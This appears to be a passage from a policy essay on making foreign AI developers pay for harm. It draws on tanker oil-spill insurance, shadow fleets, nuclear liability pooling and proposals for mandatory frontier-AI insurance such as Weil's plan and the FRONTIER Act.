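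In exchange, the convention caps what the owner must pay. For a ship of up to 5,000 gross tons, a measure of size, the cap is 4.51 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth roughly $1.40. Each further ton adds 631 SDR, up to a maximum of 89.77 million SDR, or about $126 million. For an 80,000-ton tanker, the cap is 4.51 million + (75,000 × 631), or about 51.8 million SDR ($73 million). An owner who causes a spill deliberately or recklessly loses the cap, but the insurer keeps it and so always knows the most it could have to pay.

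A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must have insurance or another guarantee enough to cover its liability cap. A government certifies this cover, and the ship carries the certificate. Member states must also ensure that every such tanker entering or leaving their ports is insured, even if the country whose flag it flies never joined the convention.

Victims can sue the insurer directly. The insurer can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the owner is bankrupt or has missed a premium, but it can refuse if the owner caused the spill through wilful misconduct.

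These rules address most of the points where the Ohio hospital's claim against its chatbot developer could fail. Courts in the country where the oil caused damage have jurisdiction. Other member states must recognise their judgments without reopening the merits, and the insurer has already promised to pay. Member states that own commercial tankers also give up sovereign immunity, which protected CNBM Group in the drywall litigation.

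The convention protects the company that hired the ship from liability, unless that company intended the damage or acted recklessly. A tanker's customer therefore faces much less risk than a deployer would under the AI LEAD Act. The drafters could spare customers because they had already made someone else responsible for paying.

Spills often cost more than the owner's cap, so a second treaty set up the 1992 Fund. Its money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member state. The Fund raises the total available for one spill to 203 million SDR, and it pays when neither the owner nor an insurer can. Countries that join an optional third layer can claim up to 750 million SDR. IOPC Funds puts total payments at about $1 billion over nearly 160 incidents.

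### The Erika

In December 1999 the Erika, a Maltese-flagged tanker, broke in two off Brittany and spilled almost 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The registered owner was a Maltese company controlled by an Italian shipowner. The limits then in force capped its liability at about €12.8 million.

The ship's insurer, Steamship Mutual, guaranteed that sum at a court in Nantes. In January 2000 the insurer and the Fund opened a claims office in the Breton port of Lorient, where an oyster farmer or hotel owner could ask for compensation without finding the shipowner or suing anyone. The office received 7,131 claims for about €389 million.

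Only about €185 million was available, so the Fund at first paid half of each approved claim. The French government and the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, agreed to be paid last. That left enough for the Fund to start paying the other approved claims in full in 2003. Claimants eventually received €129.7 million, with €12.8 million from the insurer and €116.9 million from the Fund.

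Compulsory insurance therefore supplied only a tenth of the money, and companies that import oil supplied the rest. Today's limits would raise the insurer's share by about half, but the Fund would still pay most of the bill. In 2012 France's highest court held that Total had been reckless in vetting the ship, so Total lost the convention's protection and was liable for damages that the Fund had not covered.

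### American certificates

The United States did not join the 1992 convention. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Under the U.S. Code, most vessels over 300 gross tons, and tank vessels over 100, need evidence that they can pay for a spill before they use American ports or waters. Without that evidence, a ship can't get clearance to sail, and the government can also turn it away, detain it or seize it.

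The evidence must cover the owner's maximum liability under the act, whose caps are higher than the convention's. In 2023 the Coast Guard set the cap for a large double-hulled tanker at $2,500 per gross ton. A tanker of 80,000 gross tons would therefore need $200 million of cover, nearly three times the convention's cap for the same ship.

The ship's operator applies to the U.S. Coast Guard for a certificate of financial responsibility, usually with a guarantor's backing. The guarantor must agree in writing that claimants can sue it directly, up to the guaranteed amount. The guarantor can cancel with 30 days' notice but stays liable for earlier spills. Both the operator and the guarantor must name an agent in the United States to accept legal papers, and if the agent can't be found, a claimant can serve a Coast Guard official instead. Of these requirements, the AI LEAD Act would include only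 the one to name a U.S. agent.

An operator can also insure itself, but the U.S. Coast Guard measures the operator's wealth by counting only its assets in the United States and subtracting its debts worldwide. Under this test, a developer with $1 billion in Hangzhou and $10 million in California would be worth at most $10 million, which is close to what an American victim could hope to collect.

The program nearly failed at the start, in 1994, when the mutual insurers that cover most of the world's ships refused to act as guarantors, mainly because they did not want claimants to sue them directly. Shipowners warned that oil deliveries would stop, but specialist companies, several of them in Bermuda, sold the guarantees instead, and tankers kept arriving. By late 2021 the program had 14 insurance guarantors and 26,163 certified vessels. The new guarantors had advantages that AI insurers lack.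 They could study decades of spills, and most of their customers already had ordinary pollution cover from the mutuals.

### Iranian oil in 2012

About a dozen of these mutuals, known as P&I clubs, insure roughly 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share large claims and buy reinsurance together, much of it in Europe. This gave the European Union influence over oil that was never shipped to Europe. From July 1, 2012, the EU barred European insurers and reinsurers from covering tankers that carried Iranian crude.

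Asian refiners did not have to obey European sanctions, but they still needed insured ships. Japan's parliament agreed to guarantee up to $7.6 billion for each tanker. South Korea stopped importing Iranian oil for about two months. Buyers in China and India relied more on Iranian ships and on Iranian or state-owned insurers.

Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012. Insurance was only one cause, because the EU had also stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States was threatening foreign banks that handled the payments. Japan's guarantee is better evidence of how much insurance mattered, because a government would hardly have risked billions of dollars per ship if importers could easily have replaced the clubs' cover.

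The restrictions also gave Iran and its customers practice in managing without European insurers. In December 2022 the G7 countries and the EU tried a similar measure against Russia, letting their insurers cover Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Traders responded by buying old tankers and either insuring them elsewhere or running them uninsured.

### Tankers with doubtful cover

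Estimates of the size of the resulting "shadow fleet" vary with the definition. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) cites a figure of about 1,000 tankers, or 15% to 20% of the world's tanker fleet. Gidron's *Q1 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts 2,108 vessels.

Some of these ships have policies from insurers whose finances are hard to check, and others carry worthless certificates. In 2024, Norway's financial regulator acted against Ro Marine, which had sold ship insurance without a license, reportedly using forged documents. Journalists from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK and its partners found that shadow tankers had been sailing with Ro Marine's certificates.

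In summer 2026 the Caroline Bezengi, a 25-year-old tanker carrying 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman. By August 11 the slick covered almost 400 square kilometers (AlaaElDin, Saul and Abnett, 2026, *Oman Says Spill From Grounded Shadow Oil Tanker Covers 400 Square Kilometers*). FleetLeaks reports that the registered owner had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry for fraud, and no insurer had come forward. It estimates that the cleanup will cost $200 million to $500 million.

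A tanker of that size should have had about $73 million of cover under the convention. Oman belongs to the 1992 Fund, so victims there can still claim up to 203 million SDR, or about $284 million. That may not be enough, and the money would come from oil importers around the world, who had no part in the voyage.

The convention's port checks do little about such a ship if it loads in Russia and unloads in a country that accepts its papers. The ship never enters port in the coastal states along its route, and the duty to check insurance does not cover ships that are only passing. Members must also accept one another's certificates. A government that doubts whether an insurer can pay may ask the issuing government for consultations, but it may not simply disregard the certificate.

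European governments have therefore begun checking ships at sea. In August 2026 EU naval forces boarded the tanker Sun in the Mediterranean to verify its flag, their sixth such inspection in recent months (Schuler, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). A government that detains an uninsured tanker is left to look after its cargo. The Smyrtos, which Britain seized in the English Channel in June, was still anchored off southern England on December 3 with more than 113,000 tonnes of oil aboard (Schuler, *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil*, 2026).

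The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) thinks Europe's detentions are working, according to The Maritime Executive's *CREA*. But shipowners have adapted. CREA has counted 107 tankers that have moved to the Russian flag since the start of 2025, enlarging Russia's registry by 36%, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026). A navy can board a ship with a false flag much more easily than one that Russia openly claims.

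Rosanes (2026) reports in *Shipping's two-tier system is now a structural risk, nations warn* that the Consultative Shipping Group, which represents maritime governments, now treats uninsured fleets as a permanent feature of shipping. Some of the ships might still return, and The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Industry Highlights Conditions to “Rehabilitate” Shadow Fleet* describes discussions in the United States and elsewhere about readmitting them.

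Sanctions probably caused most of this damage. When insurance mainly paid for spills, its cost was modest and it gave tankers access to nearly every port, so few owners had reason to avoid it. Once insurers also had to enforce limits on whose oil could be shipped, anyone trading the restricted oil had a strong reason to leave the system, and coastal victims of spills lost the cover. A government that used AI insurance rules to keep Chinese models out, rather than to compensate victims, could likewise push developers away from insurance.

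### What could play the part of a port

The tanker rules worked because a ship has to stop at a port for each cargo, and an official there can ask for its insurance certificate. The insurers were also few enough for governments to examine them rather than thousands of shipowners. Because most trading countries followed common rules, an owner could use one policy almost everywhere.

An AI service doesn't pass through customs, but a developer that sells subscriptions has to get paid. There are few card networks and payment companies such as Stripe, and the largest have American offices and assets. A law barring them from paying an uninsured developer would affect sales through the developer's own website, which an app store can't control. The Ohio hospital could then sue a guarantor with money in the United States for its $4 million.

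Congress tried something similar with offshore gambling in 2006, when it told banks and card networks to block payments to illegal betting sites. PartyGaming, which was listed in London, promptly stopped taking bets from Americans, but PokerStars continued. In 2011 prosecutors accused PokerStars and two rivals of disguising gamblers' payments as purchases of goods such as jewelry and golf balls from fake online shops. A payment check on AI developers would probably also catch those with investors and a reputation to protect but miss some of the others.

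It would also miss free chatbots. App stores could check those for insurance, but users could still go to the chatbot's website. Internet providers could block the website, as courts in several European countries already order them to do with sites that offer pirated films, though users can get around a block by disguising their location. The requirement may be easier to enforce through business customers. A regulator could forbid hospitals and banks to use an uninsured developer's model, and inspectors who already visit them could ask for the insurance certificate.

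Whoever checked for insurance would need a simple test. Apple and Google refused to remove DeepSeek's app in Germany partly because they would have had to judge a difficult legal question themselves. The Coast Guard publishes its certificates online, so anyone can look up a ship by name. With a similar register for AI, a payment company or app store would only have to check whether the developer was listed, and the government would decide which insurers were sound.

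Cloud providers could check the same register before offering a foreign open-weight model to their customers. This would work best for the largest models, which few people can run on their own computers, and much less well for smaller ones. Someone who has downloaded a small model can keep running it without going back to the site it came from, whereas a tanker has to return to port with every cargo.

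## Mandatory insurance for frontier AI developers

In July 2026, Weil proposed that Congress require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to buy liability insurance. Their insurers would also assess how safely they worked. The requirement would be similar to the rule that tanker owners must show they can pay for a spill before they enter port. The proposal does not discuss foreign developers, although they would be the hardest to force to buy insurance.

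### Insurers as safety assessors

Weil offers insurance as an alternative to a plan in which government-licensed private firms, called independent verification organizations, would assess developers. Developers would usually choose and pay their own assessors, so Weil expects the assessors to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis, when they competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. A developer would pay its insurer too, but an insurer that approved a dangerous developer would have to pay for the harm.

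The government would set the minimum cover for different activities and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would write safety rules into their policies and hire specialists to judge the models, so the government would not have to judge them itself. Weil's precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing firm that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical risks.

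A policy would run for a year and cover the developer's whole business. The insurer would reassess the developer if it began a new frontier training run, published the weights of a model it had offered only as an online service, or built a model with abilities the insurer had not evaluated. The existing policy would cover smaller updates.

Annual insurance policies are a poor fit for models with published weights, because copies can stay in use for years after a policy lapses. CSIS reports that the specialist insurer Testudo sells AI cover on a claims-made basis, which generally means that a policy pays only for claims made while it is in force. A mandate would have to require developers to buy several years of cover before releasing weights, because a developer with no presence in the country would have little reason to renew.

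Some disasters would be too large for any insurer to cover. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Insurers would go bankrupt long before paying such a sum, so they have little reason to include it in their premiums. Weil would therefore also require them to disclose their risk assessments and hold them accountable for false ones. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe, all frontier developers could owe a share of the damages above the insured amount, and the government could cover part of the rest. Weil also favors punitive damages after near misses, though a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce them.

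### The nuclear precedent

The idea of shared charges comes from nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because, according to CSIS, private insurers would not cover reactors at a price utilities could afford. Each large reactor site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor in the scheme owes up to about $158 million, which raises total coverage to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide how to handle any loss beyond that.

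*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) adapts this model to AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Their liability would be capped so that insurers knew the most they could lose. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. This would reduce litigation and spare insurers from covering the same accident under several companies' policies.

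Trout would make the insurance compulsory partly because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium turns a remote and uncertain loss into a bill due now. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the liability cover required for nuclear plants, also employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those that score badly. When one utility ignored warnings, the industry's own safety institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

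The comparison has limits. CSIS points out that the United States has only about a hundred reactors, all at known sites under one regulator, while a flaw in one AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

### A strict liability bill without insurance

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, another model bill for state legislatures, would also make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, but it would not cap their liability or require insurance. It covers events such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by altered versions of the model.

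The bill would let victims collect the full award from any frontier developer in the model's "chain of development". This would help victims if an American frontier developer had fine-tuned an absent developer's model. The chain also includes the developer of a model that someone else distilled, meaning that they trained a new model on its answers. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. If a court accepted such an accusation after a catastrophe, an American developer might have to pay for harm caused by a Chinese model that was distilled from its own without permission. The bill would let the American developer argue that its part was too remote.

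Most American companies that adapt Chinese models use far less computing power than the threshold, so the bill would not make them liable. It would also exempt ordinary deployers and distributors. But it preserves other claims, so victims could still sue any of these companies for negligence or for selling a defective product.

### When nobody else is liable

Trout's exclusive liability would remove those other claims. Suppose a power company in Ohio lets an AI agent from an uninsured Hangzhou developer manage its grid, and the agent causes a winter blackout that kills 120 people. Under Trout's rule, the families could sue only the developer, which could ignore them. The power company would owe them nothing, even if it had been careless, whereas under ordinary negligence law they could at least try to sue it.

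Exclusive liability works for a nuclear plant because the operator needs a license and insurance to run it and cannot move it abroad. Trout's version also depends on compulsory insurance, so it is weakened when a developer evades the requirement, and a developer with no presence in the country is best placed to do that.

American nuclear law is less exclusive than Trout's proposal. Victims can sue a company that supplied a faulty reactor part, but the reactor operator's insurance pays on that company's behalf. Lawyers call this economic channeling. Most other countries with nuclear power let victims sue only the operator. If AI law followed the American approach, the families could sue the power company, and the developer's insurer would pay. If the developer had no insurer, the power company would still be liable.

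Alternatively, a legislature could protect deployers from liability only while the developer had valid insurance. This would be a form of stand-in liability, but a deployer could avoid it by checking a public register before choosing a model. The families would then always have either an insurer or an Ohio company to sue.

### Who must insure, and with whom

Congress cannot stop a company from training a model in Hangzhou without insurance, so an insurance mandate would have to apply when the developer sold its model to Americans, or fall on the American companies that offered it. A developer that only published its model's weights might never do anything in the United States that required a policy.

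The choice of insurer matters as much as the duty to insure. Weil would have the government check insurers' solvency and conduct, but American insurance regulators, mostly state officials, have little power over a company that insures Chinese firms from Beijing. CSIS reports that PICC, a large state-controlled Chinese insurer, has tested cover for claims that AI-generated content infringes copyright or damages reputations, but such a policy would not pay for a patient's kidney failure. Liability policies sold outside North America also often exclude American lawsuits. Even if the policy covered the claim, the patient might have to pursue the insurer in China instead of the developer.

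One solution is to accept only insurers with a license or a trust fund in the United States. A Chinese insurer could still take most of the risk through an arrangement called fronting, in which an American insurer issues the policy and the Chinese insurer agrees to reimburse it. The American insurer would owe the victim even if the Chinese insurer never reimbursed it, so it would probably demand collateral first. The law should also let victims sue the insurer directly, as they can with tankers.

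A mandate should also address captives, which are insurers that a company owns and uses to cover its own risks. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored setting one up. If a Hangzhou developer insured itself through a captive in Hong Kong, it would have a certificate of insurance, but its money would be no easier for claimants to reach.

### Inspecting a laboratory abroad

An insurer would want to know how a developer tests its models, protects unreleased weights and decides what to publish. Chinese data laws could stop a developer in China from sending some records of this work abroad. American export controls might limit how much American specialists could help a Chinese laboratory. The insurer could hire local inspectors, but it would have to trust a report it could not easily check.

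An insurer could learn a good deal about a foreign developer's model without visiting the developer. Anyone in the United States can download an open-weight model and test it, whereas outsiders may have little access to a closed American model. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that restricted releases left insurers unable to evaluate the most advanced models. A foreign developer's open-weight model may therefore be easier to assess than an American developer's closed one.

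Tests of a finished model cannot show whether thieves could steal the next one, or whether the developer would withdraw a model that proved dangerous. An insurer could charge more for that uncertainty or refuse to sell a policy. Either would give a developer that wanted American customers a reason to let the insurer inspect its operations.

### Charging other developers after a disaster

Price-Anderson's shared charges work because a reactor cannot leave the country to avoid them, whereas an AI developer can leave the market. CSIS describes an industry proposal with about $500 million of private cover and a shared pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. If six developers split a $20 billion charge equally, each would owe about $3.3 billion, two and a half times the $1.32 billion cash balance that MiniMax reported in June 2026. A foreign developer in the pool that earned $100 million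 a year from Americans would probably give up those sales rather than pay.

The scheme could make foreign members provide a bank guarantee in advance. Guaranteeing $3.3 billion at a 1% annual fee would cost $33 million a year, a third of that developer's American earnings. Charges based on size or computing power would be easier for small developers to afford.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the pool paid for harm by developers that never joined. Members would then be paying for accidents they had little power to prevent, but without that coverage the victims would get nothing from the pool. European motor insurers handle a similar problem with foreign cars through the Green Card system, in which an insurers' bureau in the country of the accident pays the victim and recovers the money from the bureau in the car's home country. An AI version would need Chinese insurers to join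 and to keep reimbursing American ones, which seems unlikely at present.

Terrorism insurance covers the victims, so nobody has to collect from the terrorists. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the federal government shares insurers' losses on policies held by American businesses. Weil cites the act as a model for a public backstop and notes that it limits total payouts to $100 billion a year. A similar backstop could compensate people harmed by a foreign developer that can't be made to pay, but it would give the developer no reason to be careful.

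### Insuring the developer or its customers

Suppose a Hangzhou developer licenses an AI agent to 20 American companies. Across all of them, there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that causes $200 million of harm, so the expected harm is $2 million a year. Insurers charge twice the claims they expect to pay.

If the developer lets an American insurer inspect its laboratory, it can buy $200 million of cover for $4 million a year, or $200,000 for each customer. The premium is 2% of the amount insured. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) assumes an average premium of 2% to 3% for American property and casualty insurance, but expects insurers to demand more than 10% for catastrophic AI risks.

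If the law makes the customers insure instead, each needs its own $200 million policy, because the accident could happen at any of them. Each customer's share of the expected harm is only $100,000. But suppose their insurers, who cannot inspect the laboratory, treat the agent as five times as dangerous as it is. Each customer then pays $1 million, for a total of $20 million, which is five times what the developer would have paid.

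Insuring the developer also does more for safety than insuring its customers. If a safeguard costing $500,000 a year halved the risk, the developer would save $2 million in premiums and would want to buy it. If the customers held the insurance instead, their insurers would not see the safeguard and would not lower premiums, so the developer would install it only if customers insisted.

Victims might still prefer the customers' policies. If one flaw caused a $200 million accident at each of five companies in the same year, their policies would pay $1 billion in total, while the developer's policy would pay at most $200 million. But the risk of so many claims at once could stop insurers from selling that many policies on the same model. Companies would also struggle to buy this much cover today. CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million, so a company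 that caused a $200 million accident would have to pay at least $150 million itself.

A compromise would be to make the developer buy an American insurer's policy that also covers its customers, as manufacturers' policies often cover the shops that sell their goods. The customers would need their own policies only if the developer refused.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

Weil suggests adding an insurance requirement to the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

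The bill covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It has no nationality test, so a Hangzhou developer that sold such a model to Americans would be covered. Every frontier developer has basic duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. Companies must also register and hire auditors if, over three years, they have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending need a licensed verification organization.

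Many foreign developers could fall below these thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion active parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer Chinese models probably use more, but the bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. The spending test also counts only money spent in interstate or foreign commerce. American law generally uses "foreign commerce" to mean trade with the United States, so Alibaba could argue that its spending on computing inside China does not count.

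A large developer that failed to register would owe $10,000 a day, but one with no presence in the United States could refuse to pay. The bill does not require developers to name an American agent to receive court papers. Its strongest power over absent developers is probably an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce suspending a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe. The order would bind anyone who knew of it and helped the developer offer the model. An American cloud company that kept running the model could owe up to $10 million a day. But the order takes effect only when officials serve it on the developer, and serving it in China could be slow.

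### What the act does to liability

The FRONTIER Act would not let victims sue developers, so it would not give them the federal claim they need to use Rule 4(k)(2), the rule that let the film studios count MiniMax's contacts with the whole United States. Any penalties would go to the government.

The bill would leave most state liability law in place. It stops states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. It preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill does target them, but it would probably survive too, because paying for harm is not one of the three areas.

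A state version of Weil's plan would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. A state might be allowed to require only that developers carry insurance, but a developer could argue that requiring it to let the insurer assess its safety work amounts to an outside audit. Congress could avoid this dispute by requiring the insurance itself.

It would also have to reconsider the immunity that the bill gives verification organizations. They would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that they caused through willful misconduct. Weil wants assessors to lose money when they are wrong, so an insurer acting as a verifier should not be able to use this immunity to avoid paying a claim.

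The bill may not get that far. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee to consider it in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in January if Congress has not passed it.

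### Whether insurers would make AI safer

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use the history of cyber insurance to question whether insurance would make AI safer. Companies often hid cyberattacks, so insurers had little data. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they usually set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so better security did little to lower a customer's premium. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 caught insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have even less data and to help customers avoid liability without making their systems safer.

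CSIS replies that cyber insurers never built the means to check their customers' security, and that governments could provide such means for AI by licensing verifiers and collecting incident reports. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification plan, funded the CSIS research. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses. This is good evidence that insurers can price a new risk, but it does not show that they made satellites safer.

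Trout, who works for an AI insurer, accepts that insurance can make customers less careful. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it sometimes increases small, frequent spills but reduces catastrophic ones. Trout therefore opposes a broad mandate with low coverage limits and many competing insurers, and favors one that covers only catastrophes at a few large developers. Ideally, Trout would have these developers buy cover from a single specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Its members would have reason to watch one another because they would share the losses. Trout would also bar captives that cover only their owner. Developers would be strictly liable, because under negligence law a monopoly insurer might try to keep industry standards low.

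These conditions are harder to meet across borders. American and Chinese rivals are unlikely to let each other inspect their laboratories, so a mutual might have only American members. A mandate limited to catastrophes would also not help the Ohio hospital with $4 million in damage.

### Insurers' AI exclusions

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers have filed for AI exclusions, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. Standard exclusion wording for generative AI took effect in January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because a victim's lawsuit mentioned AI. Even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of insurance for AI risks.

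Insurers that have permission to exclude AI may still cover it. AIG, for instance, has approval but says it has no current plans to exclude AI. CSIS also cites Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars who think the fears are exaggerated. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims and expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyberattacks. A mandate could speed this up by guaranteeing insurers customers. But if insurers still refused to sell enough cover, the mandate would amount to a ban on frontier models. Trout notes that the government had to push insurers to cover nuclear plants and, after the September 11 attacks, terrorism.

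Insurance exclusions do the most harm when the developer is absent and a small deployer, such as the telehealth company in Columbus, has to pay in its place.

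## Whether domestic developers alone bear the cost

If a telehealth company in Columbus uses a Hangzhou developer's chatbot and has to pay for the developer's mistakes, American developers are not alone in bearing the cost of liability, and the foreign chatbot saves the company less than its price suggests. This weakens the objection that AI liability would cause American developers to lose their home market to foreign rivals. The objection has four premises, each partly true: liability raises American developers' costs, foreign rivals escape it, customers can switch to those rivals, and switching leaves people no safer.

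### What liability adds to a developer's costs

Victims can already sue American developers for negligence, so a new law raises those developers' costs only to the extent that it goes beyond existing law. Much of that increase comes from shifting existing losses to developers rather than creating new costs for society. If a chatbot causes $5 million of harm, for example, liability moves that loss from the victim to the developer.

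Legal fees add to the cost of liability. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) describes a study by Beech, an American manufacturer of small aircraft, of 203 crashes over four years. Investigators had attributed none of them to a defect, but Beech spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. A foreign developer that ignores a lawsuit avoids these fees as well as the damages.

In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Weil replies that critics could raise the worry about China against any domestic regulation of AI. Weil thinks it is a weaker objection to liability, because liability is more compatible with useful innovation. A developer whose models rarely hurt anyone would pay little, whereas a licensing scheme can cost a careful developer as much as a careless one.

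However, a safety standard for models on American cloud services would apply to Chinese and American models alike, while liability treats them alike only if victims can collect from both.

### Whether foreign rivals escape

In a 2024 forum post, *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, Abungu estimates that strict liability has less than a 15% chance of success, partly because the United States and China both want to lead in AI and will avoid rules that might slow them down. As evidence, Abungu notes that even the European Commission chose fault-based rules for its AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn. Abungu prefers a fault-based system in which the developer must prove that it was not to blame.

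One reader replied that the law of the country where the harm occurs would presumably apply. A Chinese developer that wants to earn money in the United States would face American liability for harm there, just as a Californian developer would. For the same reason, a developer would gain little by moving its offices abroad if it kept its American customers and assets.

Liability mostly applies where a product hurts someone, so developers generally can't avoid it by moving abroad. It is often compared to workplace safety rules, which critics say drove factories to countries with laxer ones. But those rules apply where a company makes its product, so moving the factory avoids them.

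The reply is right about the law but too optimistic about enforcement, because it assumes that the developer has assets or business in the victim's country or in another country that will enforce the judgment. Taishan had so little in the United States that the drywall owners settled for about a fifth of what they had sought. A developer that only publishes a model's weights may have no assets or business there.

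Chinese developers also face liability at home, though probably less than American developers face in the United States. Weil told The Cognitive Revolution that Chinese tort law is structured much like American law, including negligence, product liability and some strict liability. But Chinese courts award less for pain and suffering, and fewer lawyers there work for a share of the winnings, so fewer victims sue. Lower liability at home may leave Chinese developers with more money to compete abroad, but it does not change what a developer from either country would owe for an injury in Ohio.

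### A model of the remaining advantage

Let L be the expected liability for each unit of use, such as a month's subscription. An American developer bears all of L. A foreign developer bears only qL, where q is the chance that victims collect from it. If deployers or distributors pay a share s of the rest, they bear s(1−q)L and will treat it as part of the foreign product's price. The foreign product's remaining advantage is what nobody in the supply chain pays:

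(1−q)(1−s)L

Victims bear this same part of the loss themselves, so a rule that helps them collect from the developer or somebody else in the chain reduces the foreign product's advantage by the amount it helps them collect.

The figures below are made up, but they show how much the advantage depends on the type of product.

| Foreign product | L per user each month | q | s | Remaining advantage |
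|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | $1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | $0.72 |
| Enterprise service | $5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | $0.50 |
| Downloaded model run by a company | $5 | 0 | 0.8 | $1.00 |
| Downloaded model run at home | $1 | 0 | 0 | $1.00 |

The consumer app keeps most of its advantage because its users are rarely worth suing and app stores have good defenses. But if the app costs $20 a month, that $0.72 advantage is less than 4% of the price. The enterprise service keeps only a tenth of its advantage because its customers are businesses with money, and a court can redirect the payments that American customers owe the developer. Setting s at 0.8 assumes a law like section 302 of the AI LEAD Act, which makes deployers liable for absent developers. If careful deployers owed nothing and s fell to 0.3, the enterprise service would see its advantage rise to $1.75.

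The downloaded models are harder to compare because American developers that publish weights often escape liability too. The advantage in the table is relative to an American company that keeps control of its model and can be made to pay in full.

In the model, both products are equally dangerous. If the foreign enterprise service caused $6 of harm per user instead of $5, the developer and its customers would together bear 90% of that, or $5.40. The foreign service would then have higher liability costs than the American one.

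The formula also assumes that customers think about liability when they buy. A clinic that has never heard of stand-in liability will compare only advertised prices and may choose the foreign service. A clinic with little to lose may know the law and still ignore most of the risk. In both cases the foreign service would win more customers than the formula suggests.

Insurance could have the opposite effect. The formula includes only expected damages, but insurers also charge for uncertainty about a laboratory they cannot inspect. The foreign product could then lose its advantage even though its developer pays nothing.

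### Whether customers would switch

Customers can switch AI developers quickly. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, a May 2026 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research institute, cites a RAND study of the market after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The study found that Chinese language models' global share rose from 3% to 13% in two months, though no new American liability law caused the rise.

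If liability raised the price of closed models by 10%, their gap with open ones would grow from 57 cents per million tokens to 64, by Menlo Ventures' figures. The extra seven cents would probably lead few companies to switch, because most of those that care chiefly about price already had a strong reason to, and most spending has stayed with closed models despite the gap. The effect could be larger where a Chinese and an American product are equally good and cost about the same.

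Weil also argues that the United States has enough of a lead to absorb some extra cost, and expected export controls on chips to widen that lead. The argument is persuasive when customers need the most capable model, but less so for a company like Lindy, which switched to DeepSeek to save money.

ITIF is more worried about the burden of regulation on American firms. It says Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, a year's work for 355 engineers, complying with the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large online platforms. It also says American companies have paid 83% of all fines under the GDPR, although they supply only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. In its view, such burdens take money and engineers away from AI and give Chinese companies an opportunity.

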